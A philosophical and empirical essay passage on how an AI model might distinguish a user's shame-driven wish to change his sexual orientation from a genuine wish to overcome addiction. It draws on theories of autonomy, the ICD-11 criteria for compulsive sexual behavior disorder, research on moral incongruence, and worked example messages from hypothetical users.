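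On this view, Larry's wish to be straight counts if the prospect really appeals to him, perhaps because he warmly imagines a wife and children beside him in church. If he merely thinks he ought to be straight, becoming straight would not in itself benefit him. His shame counts too, even though he learned it from other people. Heathwood notes that guilt and shame involve repulsion at what one has done, which he treats as a genuine desire not to have done it. So a night with Ted would satisfy one of Larry's desires and frustrate another.

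Suppose that his parents would disown him for dating a man, and that whomever he dates, the relationship goes well.

| What Larry does | Desire for love and sex | Shame | Desire to keep his family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no pill and avoids Ted | Frustrated | Remains | Satisfied |
| Takes no pill and dates Ted | Satisfied | Probably gets worse | Frustrated |
| Takes the pill for disgust and dates Ted | Satisfied | Mostly gone | Frustrated |
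| Takes the pill for attraction and dates a woman | Satisfied | Mostly gone | Satisfied |

The pill that changes his orientation comes out best. This result is uncomfortable, but Delmas expected it when she wrote that conversion could be rational for individuals in an oppressive society. If his parents were kinder, the last two rows would be about equal.

The result depends much more on the parents than on Larry's wish. If he had no second-order desires and only wanted love and his family, the pill would still come out ahead. It might even come out ahead for a contented gay man whose parents had disowned him, if he missed them enough. Yet almost nobody would think it right to slip the pill into his coffee. His refusal rules that out, however much good the pill would do him. Larry's request removes that objection, but it doesn't show that the pill would be good for him or that anyone has to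 give it to him.

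## Which further conditions separate the addict from the ashamed man?

A desire gets no authority just from being second-order. Many philosophers have still kept Frankfurt's idea that people speak for themselves when they endorse or reject their own desires, but have added a condition that the endorsement or rejection must meet. If Mimi's wish met such a condition and Larry's did not, a designer could keep the rule of deference by adding the condition to it.

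With only two cases, though, it is easy to pick a condition that gives the answer one already wanted, so it helps to test each condition on two more.

Joseph is attracted to men and has chosen celibacy because of his Catholic faith. He spent his twenties outside the church, lived with a boyfriend for two years, and read theologians on both sides before he went back. He doesn't think his attraction makes him disgusting, but he doesn't want it to move him to act.

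Roy grew up in a white family that talked about Black people with contempt, which he picked up as a child. At twenty-five he told a racist joke at work, and a Black colleague he liked heard it and left the room. Roy was so ashamed that he couldn't sleep. He still feels a flicker of scorn when he meets Black strangers, and he wants to be rid of it.

The simplest fix, ignoring any wish that comes from shame, fails in Roy's case. Shame is apt when the thing a person is ashamed of is a real fault, just as fear is apt when the thing he fears is dangerous. Roy's contempt is a real fault. Apologizing for the joke wouldn't remove his shame, because he is ashamed of what the joke revealed about him. Other people's disapproval produced his wish, just as it produced Larry's, yet hardly anyone would want an assistant to refuse to help Roy.

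### How the wish arose

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argued that autonomy requires people to identify with their desires, and that no influence may make the process of identifying "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). His examples of such influences include manipulation, deception and withholding relevant information. He called this second condition *procedural independence*. Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification, but philosophers still discuss procedural independence.

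The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* illustrates the reason for the condition with a hypnotist who implants in someone the whole mental structure that Frankfurt requires. The victim has a desire and wholeheartedly approves of it, so he is autonomous on Frankfurt's account, even though he doesn't seem autonomous.

Nobody tricked Mimi into wanting to quit, so her wish meets Dworkin's condition. Larry's parents and pastor told him false things about gay men, but if they believed those things, they didn't deceive him. If the pastor had a happily partnered gay brother and kept quiet about him, though, he withheld relevant information, and Larry's wish fails the condition. Yet Larry would have heard the same sermons and felt the same shame either way, so it is odd for the authority of his wish to depend on how honest his pastor was. Dworkin could answer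 that even an honest influence can make the process alien, but then he needs some way to tell alien influences from ordinary ones, which the condition was supposed to provide.

Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still fall short of autonomy. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, sets a stricter requirement that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This might disqualify Larry's wish if his parents threatened him with hell. But it could also disqualify Roy's if his employer had threatened to fire him unless he changed his attitude, even though his new values would still be better than his old ones.

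John Christman's condition depends less on what other people did than on how the person would respond to it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he holds that someone is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. By his definition, someone alienated from a trait feels bad about it, feels constricted by it "as though by an external force", and wants to reject it. His example is a revolutionary who is devoted to the cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

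A person can meet Christman's condition without approving of her history. She may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. This makes the condition more plausible than one requiring an unobjectionable history, because it lets her be the judge. Christman also requires that people be able to change the traits they feel alienated from, so he doesn't count the unwilling addict as autonomous, however well she understands herself.

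Mimi's craving fails this condition and her wish to quit meets it. If a friend took Larry through the history of his own wish, including the jokes at school, the sermons and the silence about an uncle who never married, Larry might recoil from it. But he might equally be thankful that somebody taught him right from wrong.

The philosopher Paul Benson thinks the second response is likely when a norm is deeply ingrained. His example is an eighteen-year-old student who has good grades and many friends but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, makeup and figure. She probably wouldn't have resisted these standards even if she had watched herself acquire them, so she passes the historical test that Christman used at the time. Benson considers this the wrong result.

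Christman has a partial answer. He doesn't count reflection whose outcome is fixed in advance, and one cause he lists is an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. Larry's education may have been like that. But Christman admits that everyone's reflection is distorted in some ways, so his standard can't be very strict.

He also describes a case from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* that critics could use against him. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue and breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. But he is still married to someone else and has a strict Christian upbringing, so when he reflects on these feelings, he takes them for friendly concern about a relative. Reflection makes him a worse judge of himself. Something similar could happen to Larry if he decided that he only admired Ted.

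Roy's contempt may be an example of what Killmister calls "authentic alienation". In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, she argues that accounts of autonomy based on endorsement or on the absence of alienation all have trouble with such cases. Roy is thoroughly alienated from his contempt, but he is ashamed of it because he thinks it is his. If he called it a foreign force, as the unwilling addict does with her craving, his colleague might reasonably think he was making excuses.

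### Whether the wish survives the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that people can criticize a desire by exposing it to facts and logic. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy", although no therapist offers it as a treatment. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes the definition, in which the person confronts the desire with relevant information by "repeatedly representing it, in a[n] ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

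Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change a person's desires, so he excluded rewards, punishments, evaluative language, artificially induced relaxation and the influence of anyone's prestige. Aversion conditioning also presents something vividly and repeatedly, but Brandt's exclusions rule out its shocks, as well as the influence of a pastor whose approval Larry wants.

Part of Larry's wish would probably disappear, since he could hardly keep believing that gay men end up alone while repeatedly and vividly picturing couples who have been together for thirty years. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives a simpler explanation of what is wrong with such a wish. A woman wants to make money and asks a friend whether to invest in a company that she thinks is sound. The friend knows the stock is about to crash and tells her not to buy it. He objects because buying the stock would defeat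 her own purpose, and he isn't criticizing what she ultimately wants. Larry wants to avoid loneliness, and a friend could likewise tell him that he is mistaken about how to do that.

Larry's disgust is a harder case. Brandt conceded that some desires and aversions might resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Larry learned his disgust early. If no fact can change it, it is rational in Brandt's sense, so more thorough teaching by his parents would make it less open to criticism.

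Sennett makes the same complaint about addiction. An alcoholic may know that he has lost his family, his job and his friends, and still want a drink. Because he still has the desire when he knows the facts, Brandt has to call it rational. Mimi's craving might be rational in the same way. Her wish to quit would be too, in which case Brandt's test gives a helper no reason to prefer the wish to the craving.

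Hubin adds that a desire can disappear for bad reasons, so he argues that what matters is whether it *should* survive the facts. Someone who likes tripe might lose the taste for it if he kept vividly imagining where it comes from, but this would show only that he is squeamish. Larry is squeamish about sex between men. Picturing it vividly every day for a month might weaken his attraction to Ted, but that wouldn't show that the attraction was irrational.

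The philosopher Adrian Piper raises two further objections. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she argues that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Elsewhere in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, she notes that he tried to stay realistic by counting only desires that repeated reflection would *actually* weaken. But "would" still refers to a process nobody has carried out.

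### A sense of one's own worth

Benson proposed in 1994 that a person acts freely only if she sees herself as competent to answer for her conduct, given the demands she thinks others could appropriately make of her.

Benson's main example is an excitable, imaginative woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor whom she trusts, decides that she is unstable and treats her as if she were crazy. She comes to believe him and loses confidence in her own judgment. She can still reason well, and she doesn't resist what is happening to her, because the diagnosis comes from a respected science. So she could meet a condition like Christman's. Benson still thinks she lacks autonomy, because she no longer sees herself as someone whose judgment counts.

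Some gay people who trusted their psychiatrists before 1973 were presumably in a similar position, and Larry might be too. If he believes that his desires have corrupted his mind and that he should let his pastor think for him, he fails Benson's condition, and a helper has reason to wonder whether the wish he expresses is his own or his pastor's.

But shame doesn't always have this effect. Larry may find his attraction disgusting and still consider himself an honest man who can explain and defend what he does. Stoljar makes this objection using the example of the student and her beauty treatments. The student accepts the fashion industry's standards, so she can regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct by those standards. Benson's condition therefore doesn't rule her out as autonomous.

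Mimi may fail this condition, however. Years of addiction can destroy a person's trust in herself, and Mimi might tell an assistant that she's a junkie and that nobody should listen to her. On Benson's account, her wish to quit would then be less fully her own. Yet most people would think she needed more help quitting, and perhaps help trusting herself again.

### What the wish is for

Natalie Stoljar concluded that procedural conditions would never be enough for autonomy. Her argument, as Lee (2022) describes it in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, starts from Kristin Luker's interviews with women who had access to contraception, took risks with it, and had abortions after becoming pregnant. Luker thought the women had weighed costs and benefits rationally. Stoljar pointed to the norms behind their reasoning, such as the ideas that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex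 or that pregnancy proves her worth. She argued that the women could pass all the usual procedural tests and still not be autonomous.

Under Stoljar's condition, preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Her reason is that a woman who accepts such a norm accepts something false and, by internalizing it, has lost the ability to see that it is false.

The condition extends easily to Larry. He has internalized the belief that gay men are disgusting and can't see that it's false, so his wish to be straight isn't autonomous. Roy's wish rests on the true belief that Black people deserve the same respect as anyone else. Mimi wants to quit heroin because it is ruining her life, and her wish doesn't have to depend on an oppressive norm, although people despise addicts too and some of her wish may come from that.

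Other philosophers restrict content differently. Thomas Hill describes a "Deferential Wife" who hardly forms any interests of her own and counts those she has as less important than her husband's. He thinks she makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as his equal. Susan Babbitt argues that full information and a vivid imagination wouldn't change her mind, because deferring to men is part of who she takes herself to be, so she would need something like a conversion. If this is right, Brandt's procedure could also fail to change Larry's mind.

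In *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), Elizabeth Sperry argues against Stoljar's approach. According to Lee, Sperry thinks some of Luker's women may have known that the men they hoped to marry wanted proof of fertility, and in the 1960s women had strong economic reasons to marry. Such a woman could take the same risk without believing that pregnancy made her worth more. One of Luker's interviewees had stopped using contraception simply because being responsible for it kept her from enjoying sex. Similarly, a gay man in a hostile town might want to be straight just because he is tired of the hostility, without holding any false belief about gay men.

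Lee's own objection is about people who benefit from oppressive norms. Like the women Luker interviewed, a man who beats his wife to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it, can't see that his norms are false. Stoljar therefore has to count him as no more autonomous than those women. Lee finds this implausible because the man's social position gives him much more control over his life. Roy before the joke would have been a milder case.

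### The four people compared

The table applies each condition to the wish, and not to the craving, attraction or contempt that the wish is about.

| Condition | Mimi | Larry | Joseph | Roy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: nobody manipulated or deceived the person into the wish | Meets it | Depends on how honest his teachers were | Meets it | Meets it |
| Christman: the person would not feel alienated from the wish after reflecting on how it arose | Meets it | May meet it, unless his upbringing has distorted his reflection | Meets it | Meets it |
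| Brandt: the wish would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts | Meets it, but so may her craving | The part based on false beliefs fails, and the disgust may survive | Probably meets it | Meets it |
| Benson: the person sees himself or herself as competent to answer for what he or she does | Depends on whether she still trusts herself | Depends on whether he still trusts himself | Meets it | Meets it |
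| Stoljar: the wish does not come from a false and oppressive norm | Meets it | Fails | Fails if his church's teaching is false and oppressive | Meets it |

Only Stoljar's condition clearly separates Mimi from Larry, and that result depends on the table's assumption that there is nothing wrong with being gay. Larry's pastor could apply the same condition and conclude that Larry's wish rests on a true norm, so the condition can't settle the disagreement over whether being gay is wrong. It might still be correct, but anyone who uses it has to defend a view about homosexuality, as Davison did.

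The condition is also harsh for Joseph, whose choice counts as nonautonomous if his church is wrong about sex, even though he has lived the alternative and read the arguments against his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that conditions of this sort can reserve autonomy for ways of life acceptable to a particular political or theoretical outlook. People in diverse societies also disagree deeply about the worth of lives spent in obedience.

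The philosopher Andrea Westlund tries to avoid the problem by tying autonomy to whether people hold themselves answerable to criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. Only one is willing to consider and respond to other people's objections, even if they don't persuade her, and Westlund counts her as autonomous. Joseph would easily qualify. Larry would not if he refused to hear any objection. But he might if he liked to argue about scripture, and his disgust could be just as strong.

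Conditions on where a wish came from face a different problem, because other people shape nearly every wish. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader compares a girl who has learned that it is wrong for women to earn money with a boy who has learned that he should earn money because he is a boy. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but both children got their beliefs from the people around them, so the process can't explain why only hers would fail to be autonomous.

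Christman's and Brandt's conditions avoid this because they depend on what the person would feel or want after reflection, but nobody can observe that. An assistant would have to guess how Larry would react if he were better informed. Its guess would depend heavily on what its designers think reflection leads to, so they could easily attribute their own opinions to him.

### Questioning the wish without dismissing the person

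Dworkin, Christman, Benson and Stoljar all ask whether a wish is really the person's own. Serene Khader thinks a wish can be the person's own and still be bad for him. She works on *adaptive preferences*, roughly, desires that people have shaped to fit bad options. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster thought this process was unconscious and irrational.

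Khader dropped both claims. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book by the philosopher Ann Cudd, quotes her definition, which has three parts:

- The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it under conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
- There is reason to believe that people might change it if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

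The definition doesn't mention autonomy, so a helper can call a preference adaptive without implying that the person can't think for himself.

Larry's wish fits the definition fairly well. A life spent fighting his attraction with disgust is likely to go badly, he acquired the wish in hostile surroundings, and some people in his position have given it up. Mimi's and Roy's wishes don't fit, because getting rid of an addiction or of racial contempt is compatible with a good life. Joseph's probably doesn't either, unless celibacy itself prevents a person from flourishing. Someone who assumed that Joseph must be miserable could be making a common mistake that Khader calls "confusing difference with deprivation".

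Khader's definition therefore sorts the four people roughly as most readers would, but it depends on some idea of what flourishing is. She deliberately keeps that idea vague and wants outsiders to work out the details with the people they hope to help, though Larry's pastor would still dispute the result.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) explains why she leaves autonomy out of her account. Philosophers have opposite intuitions about whether a woman who reflects and concludes that wives should be submissive is autonomous, so intuitions won't settle the question. Khader looks instead at what the concept is for, and one of its main uses is to limit paternalism. If living under oppression made people less autonomous, those with the least power would also have the weakest claim to decide for themselves.

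They would often be the best judges, too. Khader describes a teenage girl who leaves school and accepts a marriage that her parents propose. If there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage is her only route to some security, she has judged her options correctly. An outsider who puts her choice down to low self-esteem might try to keep her in school, but taking the marriage away without offering anything else could be disastrous. Larry may also know something that a helper doesn't, such as that his parents are about to disown him. A helper who puts his whole wish down to internalized stigma may never find out.

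Cudd objects that Khader infers that people are autonomous from the fact that treating them as nonautonomous harms them, which doesn't follow. She also questions calling a preference adaptive when someone is only making the best of bad options, because then the fault lies in the options. This second objection applies to Larry insofar as he wants to be straight to keep his family, and there is nothing wrong with wanting that.

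Khader mostly warns against overriding other people's decisions, and declining a request doesn't do that. An assistant's designers could therefore treat the fact that Larry's wish is adaptive as a reason not to help him pursue it, without claiming any right to stop him.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* supports Khader's approach but replaces the single term "preference" with beliefs, choices, desires and values. Larry's four reasons divide similarly into a false belief, a choice between his family and a relationship, an aversion, and a religious value. The article argues that changing people's values is especially hard on them because values are central to their sense of meaning and self, and the attempt can cause serious distress. Some people hold certain values sacred and consider it a violation even to weigh those values against something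 else. Asking Larry to reconsider what God wants may therefore hurt him far more than introducing him to a happy gay couple, even if both change his mind.

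## How could an assistant tell shame from addiction?

Most of the conditions philosophers have proposed depend on how a person came to have a wish, or on what he would think after reflection he hasn't done. An assistant has only a few sentences from the user and his answers to any questions it asks. Doctors are in a similar position when a new patient says he is a sex addict, and the World Health Organization has given them a rule for such cases.

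### A diagnosis that excludes moral distress

ICD-11, the edition of the organization's manual that dropped "egodystonic sexual orientation", also introduced *compulsive sexual behavior disorder*. Reed, First and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging experience with selected new categories in the ICD-11*, set out the requirements. For an extended period, such as six months or more, the patient has failed to control intense sexual urges and has acted on them repeatedly. At least one of these must also be true:

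- Sex has become so central that the patient neglects health, other interests or responsibilities.
- The patient has tried many times to cut down and failed.
- The patient carries on despite bad consequences, such as debts or conflict in a marriage.
- The patient carries on while getting little or no satisfaction from it.

Doctors also have to rule out other disorders, drugs and medications as better explanations. The pattern must cause marked distress or seriously impair an important part of the patient's life, such as work or family. Distress "entirely related to moral judgments and disapproval" about sexual urges or behavior is not enough.

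The previous edition had a category called "excessive sexual drive". As the sex researcher Peer Briken notes in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, it had no specific description of symptoms but mentioned "nymphomania" and "satyriasis", old names for excessive desire in women and men. Reed and colleagues object that such a category includes people who consider their desires excessive only because they don't want them. They give three examples: a woman who believes she should have no sexual impulses at all, a religious young man who believes he should never masturbate, and people distressed about being attracted to their own sex.

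The exclusion is therefore meant for people like Larry, among others. It reverses the logic of ego-dystonic homosexuality, the diagnosis in which a patient's rejection of his attraction made it a symptom. Larry would not qualify for the new diagnosis anyway, because it requires repeated behavior and he has done nothing with Ted. But the exclusion covers only distress that is entirely moral, so a man whose distress is partly moral can still qualify, as can a man who feels no distress but is losing his job.

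The World Health Organization classifies compulsive sexual behavior disorder as an impulse control disorder. It did not classify the disorder as an addiction because it thought the evidence for that was too weak, and it avoids the term "sex addiction". Its *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) does count gambling disorder as an addictive behavior.

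Professionals find the exclusion hard to apply. In *Mental health professionals' use of the ICD-11 classification of impulse control disorders* (Fuss, Keeley and colleagues, 2024), 1,090 clinicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions. One patient had a high sex drive, was distressed about it and used the label "sex addict", but had not lost control. Of the 52 clinicians who judged this case by ICD-11, only half correctly gave no diagnosis. With the old manual, 39 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the same 52 clinicians, 87 percent correctly diagnosed a patient who did have the disorder. Clinicians using ICD-11 also did better with gambling, as 73 percent gave no diagnosis to someone who gambled often and lost money but whose life was otherwise in order.

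Fuss and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may accept the patient's own label because they are uncomfortable talking about sex. A language model trained on people's writing could easily learn to accept such labels too, whatever the clinicians' reasons.

### Who feels addicted to pornography?

The psychologist Joshua Grubbs has studied people who call themselves addicted to pornography. Many of them experience *moral incongruence*, a conflict between their behavior and their moral beliefs. This conflict can distress them even if they don't watch much. Researchers usually measure moral incongruence indirectly, by asking people who watch pornography how wrong they think it is.

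Grubbs, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, proposed that people come to see their pornography use as a problem in two ways. Some have lost control of it. Others watch no more than many people do but think it wrong, and interpret the resulting distress as a sign of addiction. To test this, they pooled earlier studies. Feeling addicted or troubled had a correlation of .27 with how much people watched (in samples totaling 5,192 people), .30 with religiousness, and .58 with moral disapproval (in samples totaling 3,408). Disapproval therefore accounts statistically for about a third of the differences in how troubled people felt, and viewing for about 7 percent.

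Grubbs and colleagues also describe a one-year follow-up of 146 students and 211 other adults. Disapproval of pornography at the start predicted how troubled people felt a year later, while the amount they watched did not. In another study, students at a religious university watched less pornography than students at a secular one but felt more compulsive about it. But among patients in treatment for out-of-control sexual behavior, religiousness was unrelated to symptoms. This fits the idea of two routes, since loss of control had presumably brought these patients to treatment.

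The .58 correlation is probably too high. All seven results behind it came from the same questionnaire, which counts distress about pornography as well as loss of control. People who think pornography is wrong will naturally be distressed about watching it, so part of the correlation comes from how the questionnaire is designed. Five of the seven results also came from Grubbs's own group.

*Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* questions whether the two conditions are as distinct as the model makes them. Lewczuk, Glica and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model* that loss of control, habits of use and moral incongruence each contributed separately to feeling addicted, so all three can be present in one person.

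Newer studies give more weight to behavior. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 66,994 people to compare 34 countries. How often people watched pornography was moderately to strongly related to both problematic use and feeling addicted, while religiosity was only weakly related to them. Frequency mattered more for people who disapproved more, which suggests that disapproval mostly amplifies the effect of behavior.

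It may also do less damage by itself than the model suggests. Ince, Tiego and colleagues (2025), in *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence*, surveyed 1,356 American and 944 British men who used pornography. Between 4 and 8 percent were religious, disapproved of pornography and watched it fairly often, but showed little sign of lost control. These men did not report unusual distress, and they were not especially likely to have sought or considered treatment. But the survey's examples of treatment were doctors, therapists and naturopaths, so men who had gone to their pastor may not have counted that as treatment.

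Unlike all these people, who disapprove of something they do and could in principle stop doing, Larry disapproves of an attraction. The research is still useful to an assistant because it shows that people who say "I'm addicted" can be describing their morals as much as their behavior.

It and the ICD-11 exclusion together suggest five signs that an assistant could look for. The assistant can ask the user about each one, though any of them is sometimes misleading.

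### Would the harm remain if nobody disapproved?

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the desire would still harm the person if everyone they knew approved of it. Mimi could still die of a heroin overdose, but it is hard to see what harm Larry's attraction to his neighbor Ted would do him. Few people can answer such an abstract question about their own lives, so an assistant could change one detail and ask Larry what would be wrong if the neighbor were a woman. If he answers that nothing would, then he minds that Ted is a man and doesn't mind having a crush on a neighbor.

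Disapproval causes much of the harm in addiction too. People lose jobs and friends because others despise addicts, and Mimi buys a drug of unknown strength partly because it is illegal. Without the contempt and the ban, she would be much better off, though still in danger. The assistant therefore has to judge how much harm would remain without disapproval, and with a milder habit there may not be much.

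The question can also make real harm look unimportant. Larry would be homeless if his parents threw him out, even though their disapproval would be the only cause. The question has to cover harm to other people too. Roy's racial contempt would still hurt his Black colleague even if every white person in the office shared it.

### Has he lost control of what he does, or only of what he feels?

An assistant could ask the user what he has done in the past month that he had decided not to do. Many addicts could give a list. Larry might answer that he keeps noticing Ted, but hardly anyone can control whom they find attractive, even though they can control whether they knock on a neighbor's door.

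Whether a user reports failed attempts to stop depends on how strict his rules are. The young man who believes he should never masturbate may break his resolution every week and truthfully report many failed attempts. Grubbs and colleagues think some religious men take any lapse as proof of addiction. So the assistant also has to ask how often he masturbates and whether it has interfered with things like sleep, work or time with other people.

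Checking whether someone has recently done things she had decided not to do can also go wrong with addicts. If Mimi has been clean for four months, she has no recent lapses, but she still craves heroin and has good reason to want help.

### Does the distress follow the behavior or the disapproval?

The assistant could ask whether the user felt better during a week when the behavior happened less. A gambler who stops betting for a month has at least stopped losing money. Larry could go a month without seeing Ted and feel just as bad, because he would still be attracted to men.

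This works for Larry because he isn't acting on his desire, but it works much less well for someone who acts on a desire he is ashamed of. *Addiction or Transgression?* (Grubbs, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied 2,519 people chosen to resemble the American population. Religious people watched less pornography, but the link between how much people watched and whether they called themselves addicted was stronger among the more religious. If every lapse brings fresh shame, a man's distress will rise and fall with his behavior, as an addict's might.

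Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, studied people who had sought an assessment for pornography addiction online. Among the 350 religious participants, those who scored as sexually compulsive spent more time watching than those who did not. Among the 114 nonreligious participants, there was no significant difference in time. This is the opposite of what one would expect, though the nonreligious group was small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Even so, an assistant can't treat hours spent watching as a measure of compulsion.

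*Profiles of Alcohol Use Disorders, Problematic Pornography Use, and Compulsive Sexual Behavior* (2025) cites research suggesting that guilt leads some people to drink less but may make the problem worse in people who already have an alcohol disorder. An alcoholic who drinks because he is ashamed of drinking suffers from both shame and addiction, so it would be a mistake to conclude from his shame that he has no addiction.

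### Does the desire fit what else he cares about?

An assistant could apply Arpaly and Schroeder's idea of a well-integrated motive by asking what the user would hope for if the desire caused no trouble. Larry might describe cooking dinner with someone, or having a man to come home to when his father is ill. His attraction is connected to love and companionship, which he already values. Mimi would more likely describe a life in which she never thought about heroin. The ICD-11 sign about satisfaction also helps, because people with an addiction or a compulsion often keep doing something they no longer enjoy.

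But sexual desire doesn't have to lead to love to be healthy. Few people would call a straight man ill for wanting a fling and not a wife, and an assistant that expected more of gay men would be applying a double standard. Addictions can also be connected to things people value. A man whose friends all meet at the same bar may lose most of his social life when he stops drinking.

Shame can also distort the answer. If Larry has never let himself imagine living with a man, he may honestly reply that the attraction leads nowhere.

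### What is he afraid of losing?

An addict can usually name harm that the behavior itself does to him, such as draining his savings or damaging his health. Someone who is ashamed is more often afraid of how people would react if they knew. An assistant could ask whether the problem would go away if nobody ever found out. Larry would then avoid his parents' anger, but a gambler would still have lost his money.

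Many people would give a mixed answer. Addicts hide things from their families too, and some fear being found out more than going broke. A devout man may say that secrecy solves nothing because God would know, and he may say it out of conviction rather than shame. Larry might also find secrecy miserable simply because he would be lonely.

### Three messages

Suppose an assistant receives these messages from three users it knows nothing about.

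Victor writes: "I've lost $9,000 on betting apps since March. My wife thinks it went on the car. I delete the apps every Sunday and reinstall them by Wednesday. Help me stop wanting this."

Larry writes: "I'm addicted to my neighbor. I think about him all day. I've prayed for months and I can't control it. We're both guys and it makes me sick. Help me kill this before my family finds out."

Andre writes: "I'm on hookup apps till 4 most nights, meeting guys I don't even like. I've had two warnings for being late to work. Every time I feel filthy and swear I'm done. Help me stop wanting men."

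All three state a higher-order wish to be rid of a desire, not just to stop acting on it. The table lists what the assistant can gather from the messages alone.

| | Victor | Larry | Andre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody disapproved | The money would still be gone | None mentioned | He would still be short of sleep and close to losing his job |
| Loss of control | Reinstalls the apps within days | Only over his thoughts, as far as he reports | Goes back most nights after swearing to stop |
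| What the distress follows | Unknown | Probably his disapproval | Each night out, for reasons that aren't clear |
| Fit with what else he cares about | Conflicts with honesty in his marriage | Unknown | He doesn't like the men he meets, but might want to meet one he did like |
| What he fears losing | Probably his wife's trust | His family | Probably his job, and perhaps more |

Victor's message is the easiest to judge. He is probably ashamed, since he is lying to his wife, but he has also lost money and can't keep to a decision for four days. Neither of those facts depends on what anyone thinks of gamblers.

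Larry uses the language of addiction more than Victor does, but the only behavior he reports is praying. The assistant could ask whether he has done anything involving his neighbor Ted that he had decided not to do. If he hasn't, the assistant can learn little from the word "addicted" beyond how frightened he is. If he says he has been following Ted home or reading Ted's mail, his behavior is a problem, and it would be the same problem if Ted were a woman.

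Andre treats two problems as one. A straight man who used the apps the same way would also be awake at 4 and in trouble at work, so that problem doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval of gay men. But he would ask for help with the apps, and probably wouldn't ask to stop wanting women. Andre's final request seems to depend on that disapproval, since nothing else in his message explains it.

An assistant could easily misjudge Andre in two ways. It might notice the shame and assure him that there is nothing wrong with being gay, which is true but won't help him get to work on time. *Hypersexual Behavior Inventory for Men Who Have Sex with Men* (2026) lists lost sleep, money trouble, neglect of health and poor work among the harms that compulsive sexual behavior can cause. Or the assistant might notice the compulsion and treat his orientation as part of it. Reed and colleagues cite a study in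 which 7.9 percent of American gay men had clinically significant compulsive sexual behavior, no higher than in the general population, so most gay men who use these apps don't have Andre's problem.

Shame and addiction may also make each other worse. According to Reed and colleagues, compulsive sexual behavior among men who have sex with men is associated with minority stress, and a program designed to reduce that stress also reduced the behavior. If Andre goes back to the apps partly to escape feeling filthy, an assistant that helped him fight his attraction to men could make his nights on the apps worse.

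### What an assistant can't observe

The clinicians in Fuss and colleagues' study worked from text, as an assistant does, but experts had written the cases to include the relevant facts. Some clinicians still got the diagnosis wrong. One patient with Parkinson's disease began gambling only after starting a medication that can cause this, but just 47 percent of the clinicians using ICD-11 recognized the medication as the cause. Thirty-six percent correctly diagnosed a patient with a personality disorder and impulsive sexual behavior, and 81 percent correctly diagnosed one in a manic episode.

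Victor may not mention his pills because he doesn't know they matter. An assistant can ask whether the betting began after he started a new medication, or while he was sleeping very little without feeling tired. But it can't examine him, ask his wife whether he has changed, or check his $9,000 or Andre's two warnings.

Shame makes users' reports less reliable, and the errors are hard to correct because they run in different directions. One man may call himself an addict after watching pornography twice in a month, while another understates what he does or leaves out the detail that troubles him most. Suppose Larry writes only "Help me beat my porn addiction" and doesn't mention that the pornography shows men. An assistant that blocks the sites and plans his evenings may be helping him suppress his orientation without any way to know it. *Development and Initial Validation of a Psychometric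 Tool to Assess Moral Incongruence* describes a questionnaire, developed with 550 American participants, that has a separate scale for conflicts over sexual orientation. A question about hours of viewing would miss those conflicts. But a man who hides his attraction to men from everyone he knows may also hide it from an assistant that asks.

The assistant also can't tell who is typing. Just as rabbis asked for drugs on behalf of yeshiva students, a father could write to an assistant in his son's name, or stand behind his son while the son writes.

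Some of the missing information would emerge over time. Doctors look for a pattern that has lasted months, whereas an assistant may see only one message, sent on the worst night of someone's year. A daily record of behavior and mood could help to tell shame from addiction. Victor could safely record his bets, but if Larry started counting his thoughts about Ted, he would be on the lookout for them all day.

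## How can shame be told from conviction without reading in one's own values?

Joseph chose celibacy after living with a boyfriend. He has no addiction, and he doesn't think his attraction to men makes him disgusting. Suppose he tells an assistant that his faith is who he is, that his attraction is not, and that he wants help living by his church's teaching. The assistant asks whether he is afraid of his family. Joseph replies that it would never have asked this if he had said the opposite. People who accept homosexuality usually believe a man who says that he is gay deep down and that his religion is only something his parents put into him, and Joseph wants to know why they don't believe him too.

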